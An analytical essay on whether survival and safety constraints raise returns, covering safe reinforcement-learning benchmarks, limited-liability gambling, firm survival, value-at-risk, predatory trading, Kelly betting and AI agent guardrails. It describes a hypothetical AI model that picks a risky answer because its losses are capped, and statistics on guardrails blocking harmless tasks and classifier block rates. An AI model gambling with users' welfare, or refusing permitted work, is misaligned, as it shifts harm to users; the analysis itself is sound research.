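Researchers often compare safe learning methods on shared sets of tasks. OpenAI released an early set, Safety Gym, in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, and *CRAX* (2026) offers a newer set for faster testing. In Safety-Gymnasium, the learner earns rewards for moving or completing tasks and separately incurs costs for speeding or entering hazards. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode.

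The 2026 work on soft termination compares three versions of the MPO algorithm on eight of these tasks: one without a constraint, one with an adjustable penalty and one with soft termination. The table shows the average reward after a million steps, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | No constraint | Adjustable penalty | Soft termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 (254) | 543 (34) | 829 (1) |
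| HalfCheetah | 8,654 (979) | 2,498 (48) | 2,021 (2) |
| Hopper | 1,643 (410) | 1,269 (77) | 1,293 (0) |
| Humanoid | 2,395 (1) | 2,500 (1) | 2,683 (0) |
| CarButton | 26.0 (250) | 0.5 (62) | 15.5 (303) |
| PointGoal | 28.0 (57) | 12.9 (30) | 15.6 (60) |
| PointPush | 6.3 (36) | 2.4 (30) | 1.8 (13) |
| RacecarCircle | 1.1 (11) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (7) |

In Humanoid and RacecarCircle, the unconstrained learner already stayed within the limit, and the constraints made little difference to reward. The apparent gain in Humanoid is well within the variation between runs. In the other six tasks, the unconstrained learner exceeded the limit, and both constrained learners earned less. The largest loss was in HalfCheetah, where the learner earns its reward by running and the constraint is a speed limit. Both constrained learners lost more than 70% of the reward in that task.

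The learners with the adjustable penalty gave up reward in all six tasks and still exceeded the limit, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. Soft termination met the limit in four of the six. In CarButton it did not reduce the cost at all, and stronger settings of a related method reduced the reward to almost nothing.

These benchmarks measure how much a constraint lowers returns, but they provide little evidence about the value of survival. Breaking a safety rule does not end the episode or reduce the learner's reward, so a learner that ignores the rules keeps collecting reward. If a collision destroyed the robot, the unconstrained learner's score would reflect the loss of any later reward.

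A million steps is also a short training period for some of these tasks. The paper lists the best results within the limit from a separate collection of constrained algorithms trained for ten million steps. These were 3,297 in Ant and 64.8 in RacecarCircle, far more than any of the three MPO learners earned after a million steps, so the shorter test reflects speed of learning as well as final reward. In HalfCheetah, though, the best constrained algorithm earned only 3,337 after ten million steps, less than half of what the unconstrained learner earned after one million.

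### Giving the baseline the same advantages

A constrained learner can outscore an unconstrained one for reasons other than the constraint. In the same tests, a different learner with soft termination scored 2,779 in Ant, more than twice as much as unconstrained MPO. But that learner builds on another algorithm, soft actor-critic, and the comparison includes no unconstrained version of it. The gap is even larger between constrained policy optimisation, which scored 1,522 in Ant, and unconstrained proximal policy optimisation, which scored 45. These two also differ in how they learn, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the constraint.

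The main problem with experiments on shields is that a shield comes with a model of what is dangerous, while the ordinary baseline has to discover the danger by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that their method needs such a model and argue that any method would need one when the safe actions depend on the situation. Comparing a shielded agent with an uninformed learner therefore measures the combined value of having the model and blocking dangerous actions. To separate the two, researchers could give the unshielded learner the same model and let it practise on simulated crashes before the real task begins.

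Carr and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of shielded and unshielded learners. Their shield relies on a map of which moves are possible, without the probabilities or rewards. They used the same map to build a state estimator, which tells the learner where it might be, and gave it to some of the unshielded learners. The estimator sped up learning, but by less than the shield did. Those learners still lacked some of the information in the shield, because the estimator does not show which actions could lead to disaster later.

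When learners could see the whole situation in each task, they quickly found the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Their earlier difficulties came largely from seeing only part of the situation.

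## When survival and profit pull apart

In those experiments, designers added rules to keep a learner away from dangerous actions. The survival constraint in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* is instead a rule that stops the agent when its budget runs out. Unlike a ban on dangerous actions, this rule leaves gambles available and can even make them more attractive, because an agent that stops at zero doesn't bear losses beyond what it owned. Under this limited liability, somebody else bears the rest of the loss. A constraint can therefore raise one party's return while lowering another's.

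### Gambling with little left to lose

The paper gives its agent a budget *b* that rises and falls with its rewards. If a reward *R* is a loss larger than *b*, the agent loses only *b*. With budget *b* in round *t*, the expected value of its remaining rewards is

*v*ₜ(*b*) = E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + Σ P(*b*′ | *b*) · *v*ₜ₊₁(*b*′),

where the sum runs over all budgets *b*′ above zero. The expected value of max(−*b*, *R*) favours gambles, since it counts gains in full but cuts losses off at *b*. The sum favours caution, since the agent collects future rewards only if it survives.

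The paper's example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. The user ends the conversation when the goodwill runs out. A satisfied user adds 10 points and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant has three options:

- Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral.
- A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them 10% of the time.
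- An extreme, deeply detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied 5% of the time.

The moderate answer is worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 20 = 7 points on average, and the extreme one is worth 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 100 = 4.5. But if one round remains and the budget is 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 points, so the moderate answer is worth 8 to the assistant and the extreme one is worth 9.

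| Action | Assistant's expected reward | Expected loss borne by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Extreme answer | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The assistant picks the extreme answer, which earns it a reward of 9 instead of 8 but makes others lose 3.5 points. Because this choice already maximizes the assistant's own reward, no ban can raise its return. A ban on extreme answers would lower its reward to 8 but raise the total from 4.5 to 7.

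When an agent's budget is small, the same stopping rule can lead it to take too much risk near the end and to save slowly and carefully at the start. With one round left, the assistant prefers the risky, extreme answer until its budget reaches 50, where both answers are worth 7 points to it. With many rounds left, ruin would wipe out a long stream of earnings, so the agent becomes cautious. In the paper's calculations, the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, and instead asks for more detail and builds up goodwill one point at a time. An agent whose budget can absorb any possible run of losses picks the action with the highest true expected reward.

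Agents that calculate better may gamble more. Researchers gave language models $1 and a choice of two coins. A silver coin always added $1, and a golden one added or took away $10 with equal probability. Gold is the best first choice over three rounds, with an expected final wealth of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver, but silver is the best first choice over ten rounds. Three reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one when allowed to think as much as they needed. When told to answer fast, they chose silver in the short game too, as did two models without reasoning. The researchers present this as an illustration and claim no statistical significance.

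A first toss of the golden coin gains the player $4.50 on average, and whoever covers the unpaid $9 after a loss is $4.50 worse off on average. The silver coin gains the player $1 and harms nobody.

### Why a bigger penalty does not help

Punishing the worst outcome more severely has no effect on the assistant. If a very dissatisfied user took away 1,000 points instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10.

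Rewarding a safe outcome can work. In the last round, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral user makes asking for detail the best choice. The paper proves that a large enough bonus can always rule out a harmful outcome if some safe action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. Many problems have no such action, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The bonus also has a drawback here, because asking for detail is worth 6 points less in total than the moderate answer. A bonus for satisfied users would make things worse, since the extreme answer satisfies users slightly more often.

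The owner can also have the agent plan over more rounds, so that it has more to lose. The closer the safe and risky actions are in their chances of survival, the more rounds the owner has to add. Longer planning takes more computation and can make an agent with a small budget too cautious.

All these results are mathematical, and they assume an agent that knows every probability and plans perfectly, and an owner who can reward outcomes but not actions. An owner who could recognise extreme answers in advance could forbid them, and the assistant would then choose the moderate one. A ban on a risky action can therefore correct the incentive that a stopping rule creates, but the owner and the public benefit rather than the assistant.

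### Firms that accept eventual failure

A firm's owners can prefer a policy that leads to certain failure even if nobody else bears the losses. Dutta and Radner (1999) concluded in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that a firm that maximises profits is sure to fail in finite time, while many less profitable policies give a firm some chance of surviving forever. Economists such as Milton Friedman had argued nearly the opposite in the 1950s, that competition eliminates firms that do not maximise profits.

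Profit here means the expected discounted value of what the firm pays out. If it meant earnings, the best policy would be to pay out nothing, and investors would never see a return. In the simplest version of the model, the firm's cash reserve changes at random, with an average gain of *m* and a variance of *s* per year, and the firm fails when the reserve hits zero.

The most profitable policy is to keep all earnings until the reserve reaches some level *b*\*, then pay out everything above it. Each extra dollar in the reserve makes failure less likely, but the benefit shrinks as the reserve grows. At *b*\* a further dollar is worth exactly one dollar to the firm, so the owners may as well have it. Let *V*(*y*) be the value of the firm with a reserve of *y*, and let *r* be the interest rate. Below *b*\*, the expected growth in value has to match the interest the owners give up by waiting:

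(*s*/2) · *V*″(*y*) + *m* · *V*′(*y*) = *r* · *V*(*y*),

with *V*(0) = 0, *V*′(*b*\*) = 1 and *V*″(*b*\*) = 0.

Since the reserve never exceeds *b*\*, a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. Each time the reserve stands at *b*\*, there is some chance that it will reach zero before returning to *b*\*, so it will eventually reach zero.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a typical yearly fluctuation of $2 million, and its owners discount at 10%. The best reserve level is about $5.7 million. A firm that starts there is worth $10 million and lasts about 28 years on average.

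Dutta and Radner also give the chance that a firm survives forever if it pays out a constant amount *w* a year, less than *m*:

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

The table compares three policies for this firm, each starting with a reserve of $5.7 million.

| Policy | Chance of surviving forever | Expected discounted payments to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $5.7 million | 0 | $10.0 million |
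| Pay out $0.5 million a year | 76% | $4.4 million |
| Pay out nothing | 94% | 0 |

The policy with the best chance of survival makes the firm worthless to its owners. Managers and employees whose pay lasts as long as the firm does might still favour it. More patient owners would keep more cash, but the policy they chose would still make eventual failure certain. At a discount rate of 5%, the best reserve rises to $8.4 million and the firm's average life to about 121 years.

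Dutta and Radner show that firms that don't maximise profits can still attract the investment they need if potential firms differ enough in productivity, because a very productive firm can pay the market return without maximising its profits. In that case, practically all the firms still surviving after a long time will not have maximised profits. We therefore can't conclude from the long life of Goldman Sachs, which Taleb offers as evidence for avoiding all risk of ruin, that caution earned its owners more.

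Unlike the assistant, this firm does not gamble when it is close to ruin. Given a choice of projects, it picks the one with the highest ratio of average gain to variance when its reserve is near zero, and the one with the highest average gain when its reserve is full. The firm differs from the assistant because of two assumptions. Its reserve moves continuously and stops exactly at zero, so it never leaves a loss for others to pay. It also has no final round, so it always has future earnings to protect.

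### People who hoard cash

Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, gave people Dutta and Radner's problem in a laboratory. Each subject ran a cash account that started with 40 units and moved up or down five times a second, slightly more often up. At the start of each period the subject set a threshold, and the computer paid out any cash above it. An account that ran out of cash stayed bankrupt for the rest of the period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account disappeared. Subjects kept their withdrawals even if they went bankrupt, and earned five cents for each unit beyond the first 30 withdrawn in a period. They played 40 periods.

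In one version of the game, the most profitable policy also gave a high chance of survival, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In the other, the most profitable threshold was 7 units, at which the account survived only 15% of the time. Subjects in that version kept far too much cash in the account and did not learn to stop doing so.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, because cash left in the account was at risk and cash withdrawn was safe. Oprea calculates that a moderately risk-averse subject should have chosen a threshold of 2 to 6 units, and an extremely risk-averse one should have withdrawn everything immediately and gone bankrupt. A lower threshold would have raised the typical subject's expected earnings and made the earnings less variable. Oprea concludes that people have a bias towards survival itself.

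The bias persisted in a further test, in which 23 subjects each ran four independent accounts at once. This gave them four times the feedback and made a single bankruptcy less dramatic. The best threshold was about 11, but by the end of 50 periods the median was 23, about the same as for subjects with one account. Raising the threshold from 11 to 23 increases an account's chance of survival from 33% to about 74%, but reduces its expected withdrawals from about 42 units to 36. A cap on the cash reserve, which is nearly the reverse of a survival constraint, would have raised these subjects' earnings.

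Another 130 subjects could change their thresholds during a period. When the best policy gave an 88% chance of survival, the median threshold settled near the optimum, whether that was 11 or 22. When the best policy gave only about a one-third chance of survival, subjects chose similar thresholds in both cases, far above either optimum.

Survival pressure raised earnings in an experiment where people otherwise competed too hard. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026), four players repeatedly invested part of a budget of 100 to win shares of a prize worth 100. After each round there was a 10% chance that one player had to leave, either the lowest earner or someone chosen at random, depending on the session. In theory, players who maximise profit each invest 18.75 and earn 106.25, while players who want to survive each invest 25 and earn 100, so the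 threat of removal should have reduced earnings. When removal was random, however, players invested much more than either amount. When the lowest earner had to leave, average investment fell to close to 25 and average earnings rose. The threat helped because it reduced excessive competition. Oprea's subjects were already too concerned with survival, so more pressure to survive would not have corrected their mistake.

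### Limits that ignore the size of a loss

Many survival rules limit the probability of a disaster. Value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance, is the loss that a portfolio has a given probability, such as 5%, of exceeding over a given period. A cap on value-at-risk is meant to keep large losses rare.

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro worked out what a manager who maximises the expected utility of final wealth does under such a cap. The manager can buy protection against any state of the market, but protection against crashes is the most expensive because money is scarcest then. The cap limits how often wealth ends below the floor, but not the size of the shortfall. The manager therefore buys full protection against moderately bad markets and none against the very worst ones, up to the permitted probability. Paying for that protection leaves less money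 for every other state, including a crash.

In a small example, a manager with logarithmic utility starts with $100 and must end with at least $90 in 95% of cases. Per unit of probability, a dollar delivered in a good market costs about $0.89 today, compared with $1.25 in a poor market and $2 in a crash. The table shows the manager's final wealth under three rules.

| Market | Probability | No limit | At most a 5% chance of ending below 90 | Never below 90 |
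|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 112.3 | 109.8 | 104.0 |
| Poor | 15% | 80.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Crash | 5% | 50.0 | 48.9 | 90.0 |

The probability limit makes a bad result less frequent but the worst result slightly worse. The strict floor removes both dangers but lowers mean wealth from 104.3 to 101.2, while the probability limit lowers it only to 103.8.

The extra damage is also modest in Basak and Shapiro's calculations. Across the cases they examined, losses in the worst markets were 1% to 10% larger under the value-at-risk cap than with no limit. But in many realistic settings, they were two to ten times as large under the cap as under a limit on expected losses, which accounts for both how likely a loss is and how large. For a manager with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a 5% probability limit, they were almost twice as large under the cap as under an expected-loss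 limit of 1% of initial wealth.

The cap can also encourage gambling partway through the period. When the market has fallen and it is unclear whether wealth will end above the floor, the manager buys more shares than an unconstrained manager would, to have a chance of getting back to the floor. Further losses don't count against the cap once wealth is below the floor, much as the assistant's losses stop counting at zero. Under the expected-loss limit, the manager never holds a larger share of wealth in risky assets than an unconstrained manager would.

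These purchases affect other investors too. In Basak and Shapiro's model, managers with a value-at-risk cap make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg build on the same model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*. They find that such managers tend to reduce volatility, though the cap sometimes has unwanted effects.

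A limit on the chance of ruin can lead an agent to choose the more harmful action. With a budget of 10, the assistant's moderate answer has a 10% chance of ending the conversation, and its extreme answer has a 5% chance. A 5% limit on the chance of ruin would forbid the moderate answer and permit the extreme one. A limit of 3 points on the expected loss, counted in full, would do the reverse, because the moderate answer loses 2 points on average and the extreme answer loses 5.

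The manager with the 5% limit has a lower expected utility than one with no limit, so any benefit has to go to someone else, such as a lender. Whether a lender benefits depends on how much the manager owes. Suppose the manager owes 85 and chooses the same investments as in the table. With no limit, the lender loses 5 in a poor market and 35 in a crash, for an expected loss of 2.5. The 5% limit cuts the expected loss to 1.8, because the lender is now repaid in full in a poor market. If the manager owes only 60, the lender loses nothing in a poor market even without the limit, so the limit only raises the loss in a crash from 10 to 11.1.

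## When others react to a known constraint

A limit on the risks a manager can take can protect a lender, and a lender who knows about the limit may lend more or charge less. The manager can then gain from the limit even if it corrects no faults in the manager's decisions. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case, because the lender's response changes what the manager's policy earns. If rivals also respond to the limit, the same policy may earn less.

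### A borrower who can rule out gambling

Suppose a borrower with no money needs 100 to start one of two projects. The safe project returns 120 for certain. The risky one returns 180 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 90. The lender will accept any terms that bring back 100 on average.

If the agreed repayment is 100, the safe project leaves the borrower with 20. The risky project leaves the borrower with 80 if it succeeds and, because of limited liability, loses them nothing if it fails, so it is worth 40 to them on average. The borrower would choose the risky project, and the lender would get back only 50 on average. Asking for a higher repayment doesn't help, because even a lender who took the whole 180 would average 90. The lender therefore refuses the loan, and the borrower earns nothing.

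If the borrower can rule out the risky project, the lender provides the 100 and the borrower earns 20. This gain comes entirely from the lender's response, so a rule that the lender doesn't know about is worth nothing. Borrowers who can put in more than 40 of their own money don't need the rule, because their repayment is then below 60 and they prefer the safe project anyway.

A promise alone is not enough, because once the money arrives the borrower can earn 20 more by breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on his work explains that people can bind themselves by limiting their options or by making some of them worse.

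The borrower could agree to let the lender pay the safe project's suppliers directly, so that the borrower never holds the cash. Or the borrower could pledge a house that the lender may seize if the loan fails. The risky project fails half the time, so the borrower must value the house at more than 40 for the expected loss to outweigh the 20 gained by gambling.

### When rivals know the selling point

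Lenders often protect themselves by requiring a trader to sell if the trader's wealth falls too far. A rival who knows this threshold can profit by pushing the price towards it. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market with a few large traders. In its main example, two traders each own eight shares of an asset that will eventually pay 140 on average, and neither may own more than ten. The price starts at 116, falls by one for each share the traders sell, and rises by one for each share they buy.

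Suppose one trader must sell everything if the price falls to 110, and the rival knows this and can act first.

1. The rival sells its eight shares at an average of 112, which takes the price down to 108.
2. The trader has to sell eight shares at an average of 104, which takes the price down to 100.
3. The rival buys ten shares at an average of 105, and the price recovers to 110.

The rival has gone from eight shares to ten at a net cost of 154. Buying two more shares without the attack would have cost 234, so the attack gains the rival 80. The trader receives 832 for shares that were worth 928 at the starting price. The trader was in no difficulty until the rival attacked, and without the selling rule the attack would have earned nothing.

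In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's own version, the trader is already in trouble and both traders sell at once. The price again falls to 100 and recovers to 110. The troubled trader raises 864, when it would have raised 896 by selling in secret, and the rival gains the other 32.

The evidence that this happens in real markets is mostly anecdotal. Before the 1987 crash, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares automatically as prices fall. The Brady Report, an official inquiry, found that the prospect of these sales encouraged other investors to sell first. *Business Week* alleged that Goldman Sachs and other firms did something similar in 1998 to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that needed to sell quickly.

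### Secrecy and spare capital

Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise traders to keep their risk rules confidential and flexible. In the example, a rival who sells eight shares without triggering a forced sale pays 234 to end up with ten shares, the same as if it had not attacked, so any trading costs make the failed attack a loss. If those costs are 10, the rival should attack only if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance of triggering the forced sale. Secrecy makes attacks less attractive, but a rival who can guess the threshold may still try.

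The borrower's rule worked only because the lender knew about it, so a trader who needs both credit and secrecy faces a conflict. The lender may also trade and could exploit the information. Some hedge funds deal with several brokers so that none of them sees the whole portfolio. A fund can also disclose only general features of its portfolio, or disclose exact positions after a delay.

A fund that must reveal its positions does better to reveal them widely, because predators, the rivals that sell when the fund is forced to sell, then compete to buy the shares back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare markets in which a third of the traders are in trouble. The price falls 3.3 below the level at which it later settles when there are two predators, but only 0.3 below when there are 18 with the same total capital.

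Spare capital also helps, because a trader with larger reserves can survive a lower price before having to sell. In the two-trader example, the rival can lower the price only to 108 by selling all eight of its own shares, so it could not reach a threshold of 107 without also selling borrowed shares.

The outcome also depends on how much more the rivals can buy. If one of three traders has to sell and the other two hold less than half of what they could, they compete to buy and the price rises, so the seller gains by announcing the sale. But traders don't choose to leave that much capacity unused, because anyone who waits has to buy after the others have raised the price. If there is a 10% chance that one of the three gets into trouble, each fills about 97% of its capacity beforehand.

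### Contests for first place

A known limit can also help a rival in a contest that rewards only the leader. Suppose two fund managers have one round left, and whoever finishes ahead earns a bonus. One has 100 and the other has 120. They can bet on the earlier coin, which adds 50% of the stake or takes away 40%.

If the trailing manager stakes the Kelly fraction, a quarter of the fund, heads brings only 112.5, whereas staking everything brings 150 half the time. If the leader holds cash, a 25% cap cuts the trailing manager's chance of the bonus from 50% to zero. A leader who knows about the cap can therefore be sure of winning by holding cash. Without the cap, the leader can be sure only by copying the other manager's bet, which requires knowing what it is.

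Investors may also care about their share of total wealth. Orr (2017), in *Evolution, finance, and the population genetics of relative wealth*, borrows methods that biologists use to study competing genes. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017), in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, extend this work to longer horizons. In their example, an asset doubles or halves with equal probability, so the Kelly fraction is 50%. The table uses their formula to find the stake that maximizes an investor's expected share of two investors' combined wealth after one round.

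| Investor's starting share | Rival stakes nothing | Rival stakes 50% | Rival stakes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 81% | 50% | 19% |
| 50% | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The richer investor protects the lead by staking closer to what the rival does, while the poorer one moves away from the rival's stake. Against a Kelly bettor, the Kelly fraction is the best reply at any level of wealth. When the rival stakes nothing, an investor with 20% of the wealth gains little by departing from the Kelly fraction. Staking everything gives an expected wealth share of 22.2%, compared with 21.5% for the Kelly fraction.

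Lo and colleagues point out that, over an infinite horizon, an investor's wealth only needs to grow faster than a rival's for the investor to end up with practically all the wealth, so many bet sizes besides the Kelly fraction will work.

### Kelly betting as a contest strategy

The case for Kelly betting as the best contest strategy is stronger than the fund managers' example suggests. In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, Bell and Cover (1988) consider two investors who start with equal capital, know the odds, and are judged by the ratio of their final wealth. They prove that both should hold the Kelly portfolio, even for a single round, for any payoff that increases with that ratio. But for some payoffs, each investor must first take a fair gamble with the starting capital.

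The proof relies on the fact that a rival's final wealth divided by a Kelly bettor's averages at most one. With the coin, a rival who bets everything has 1.33 times as much as the Kelly bettor after heads and 0.67 times as much after tails, which averages exactly one. An investor who wants the largest expected share of combined wealth therefore needs no extra gamble.

A rival can finish ahead of an ordinary Kelly bettor about 99% of the time. The rival first takes a fair gamble that turns 100 into 101 with about 99% probability and loses everything otherwise, then copies the Kelly portfolio.

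Bell and Cover (2011), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, show how a Kelly bettor can defend against a rival. The bettor first swaps the starting capital for a random multiple of it, drawn uniformly between zero and two. Suppose the rival ends up with *Y* times what the Kelly portfolio alone would have produced. The rival finishes ahead only if the random multiple is below *Y*, which happens with probability at most *Y*/2. Since *Y* averages at most one, the rival finishes ahead at most half the time.

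This defence has a 25% chance of losing more than half the capital before any investment begins, so many survival constraints would forbid it. A trailing investor needs an even bolder gamble. If both fund managers can take any fair gamble, the trailing manager, who has 100, should accept a one-in-six chance of losing everything and otherwise draw an amount between zero and 240. This gives a 42% chance of winning the bonus even if the leader also plays perfectly, and a ban on ruin would lower that chance.

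### Which traders survive in a market

In these contests the odds are fixed, but in a market the traders' own purchases set the prices. *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) reviews Blume and Easley's 1992 model, in which each trader follows fixed rules for saving and investing. The trader whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth eventually owns everything. A trader achieves this growth by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, which is a form of Kelly betting. A rational trader whose preferences lead to a different strategy can end up with less wealth than an irrational one.

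Caution matters less if traders can also choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study complete markets, where traders can insure against every possible event. Which traders survive then depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, and not on their attitude to risk. In the simplest case, the trader with the highest value of

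log(discount factor) − D(*t*‖*b*)

survives and the others vanish, where D(*t*‖*b*) is the earlier measure of error in beliefs. For the bet that wins 55% of the time, believing 62% costs 1.02% a round. A trader with that belief and a discount factor of 0.99 would still outlast a perfectly informed trader with a factor of 0.97, who would lose ground by about 1% a round.

Impatient traders have not necessarily made a mistake, because they preferred to spend early. So survival is no better a measure of success for them than it was for Dutta and Radner's firms.

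In incomplete markets, where traders cannot insure against some risks, accurate beliefs may not be enough to survive. Overoptimistic traders can push prices so high that better-informed traders prefer to spend now and save less, and are eventually driven out of the market.

Traders with inaccurate beliefs can lose almost everything when markets let them bet freely on those beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge market rules when traders disagree, and describes when restrictions such as borrowing limits are desirable for the market as a whole.

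### When everyone adopts the rule

A constraint that lowers an agent's returns when it adopts the constraint alone can raise them when its rivals adopt it too. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 40, which goes to the faster firm. If they are equally fast, each has an even chance of winning. Skipping safety checks makes a firm faster but causes losses of 10 on average. The table shows one firm's expected profit.

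| | Rival keeps the checks | Rival skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the checks | 20 | 0 |
| Firm skips the checks | 30 | 10 |

Requiring only one firm to keep the checks lowers its profit by 10 whatever its rival does. Requiring both to keep them raises each firm's profit from 10 to 20, because speed affects only which firm gets the contract. If skipping the checks also earned a firm 15 from the customer, each would make 25 when both skipped them, and the joint rule would cost each firm 5.

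The economist Robert Frank gives a similar example in Evonomics' *Human Nature*. Shops along a road put up ever larger signs because each sign has to stand out from its neighbours. A size limit on every shop's sign can stop this, but a shop that limited only its own sign would lose customers.

Agents can sometimes maintain a joint rule without a regulator. Suppose the two firms compete repeatedly, and once either sees the other skip the checks, both skip them from then on. A firm that skips first gains 10 once and then loses 10 in every later contest. The firms will keep the checks if the chance of another contest after each one is at least 50%. If a firm notices only one breach in five, that chance must be at least 83%. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the 2005 economics award lists hidden actions among the obstacles to cooperation, along with short horizons, infrequent contact and large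 numbers of participants.

Keeping spare capital in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's market also costs each trader much less when every trader does it. Suppose three traders start with no shares and can each buy up to ten, and the price is 100 plus the total number of shares they hold. If they buy at the same pace, each pays 1,150 for ten shares. If only one trader pauses at four shares and waits for the others to finish, that trader pays about 1,186. If all three pause at four and later resume together, each still pays 1,150.

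If one of the three traders has to sell during this joint pause, the price rises from 112 to 120. With a 10% risk of trouble and no joint rule, each trader would hold nearly ten shares, and the same forced sale would push the price from 129 down to 115 before it recovered to 120. The joint pause therefore prevents a fall that could force a second trader to sell. It costs the traders nothing only because the model has no interest rate and no other large buyer who could step in while they wait.

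A rule to sell at a threshold becomes more dangerous when many traders adopt it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen prove that the more traders are expected to sell, the more wealth each trader needs to survive. In one of their examples, a loss forces one trader to sell, and the falling price can then push three others, who would otherwise have survived, below their thresholds.

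## "Safety pays" as a sales argument

Companies that sell safeguards for AI agents, and consultants who advise the buyers, often promise that the safeguards will pay for themselves. An AI agent here is a language model that acts for its user, for example by running commands or moving money. A guardrail is a check that blocks some of the agent's actions, much as a shield does for a learner. The argument for buying one usually runs as follows:

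1. Ruin ends all future returns.
2. This guardrail prevents ruin.
3. The guardrail therefore raises returns.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the guardrail may block more gains than the losses it prevents. For example, a guardrail that blocked every action would prevent ruin, but it would also keep the agent from earning anything.

### What the sellers measured

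In its 2025 Responsible AI survey, the consultancy PwC reported that 58% of executives say responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency. "Responsible AI" covers practices such as testing, monitoring and access controls. PwC asked 310 American business leaders to pick the biggest benefits they thought organisations "can gain" from such practices, with no limit on the number of answers. The survey collected opinions about possible benefits and did not measure returns.

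EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* calls responsible AI "a performance lever" and says the latest data proves it. The data come from a survey of 975 senior executives (Insurance Journal, 2025). Those whose companies had real-time monitoring and oversight committees more often reported that AI had improved revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction. EY reports no comparison of the same companies before and after they added these controls. The trade site CIO Dive still reported that guardrails "are proving to be useful" for revenue growth.

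McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* also concludes, from data on about 500 organisations, that spending on responsible AI is "not a tax on innovation". Organisations that spent $25 million or more on it were far more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by over 5%. But companies that can spend that much on safeguards are probably large and have probably spent much more on AI itself, and McKinsey reports no adjustment for either.

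Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports usage data for the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a program called a classifier identifies and blocks the agent's risky actions, replacing prompts that ask the user to approve each action. Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. They chose to use it, so they may have been more active programmers already, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more profit. Any real gain would also come largely from removing a constraint, because the older system stopped the agent at every prompt.

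### Where the argument can fail

Many losses are recoverable. EY's respondents put their average loss from AI problems at $4.4 million, but the survey covered only companies that had survived, so it can't be used to estimate how often such problems ruin a company. In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, Yaron Schneider of the software company Diagrid describes an agent that fails at step nine of a ten-step job. If the system saves its progress, the agent resumes at step nine and little is lost. Schneider also argues that limiting an agent's access to data is cheap before deployment and very expensive after a breach, but he gives no figures.

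A guardrail can also miss the most expensive errors. Suppose 99 errors cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. A guardrail that catches only the $1,000 errors stops 99% of the errors but only 9% of the loss. A guardrail that works well on one kind of error may also work less well on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the same guardrail flagged 85% of one set of violations and 54% of another.

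Sellers may not mention the good actions that a guardrail blocks. *SkillGuard* (2026) reports that a permission check cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 87.1% to 80.6%, and all of the drop came from one of three agents. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers credited a set of guardrails with 129 safety gains, but in 55 runs the agent left harmless work undone. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) finds that some guardrails with strong safety scores often stop attacks by blocking the user's task too.

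The overhead of running safeguards is smaller and easier to measure. AgentGuard's guardrails raised the mean cost of a task by 2.5%, from $0.158 to $0.162. *StepGuard* (2026) checks every action an agent takes, which adds about 2.5 seconds to a task and accounts for 7% of its total time.

The benefit also depends on what the guardrail replaces, as with the shielded learners and their uninformed rivals. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests many hardly read them. Auto mode is a large improvement over such users, but it would let through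 more than twice as many dangerous commands as a reviewer who catches 95% of them.

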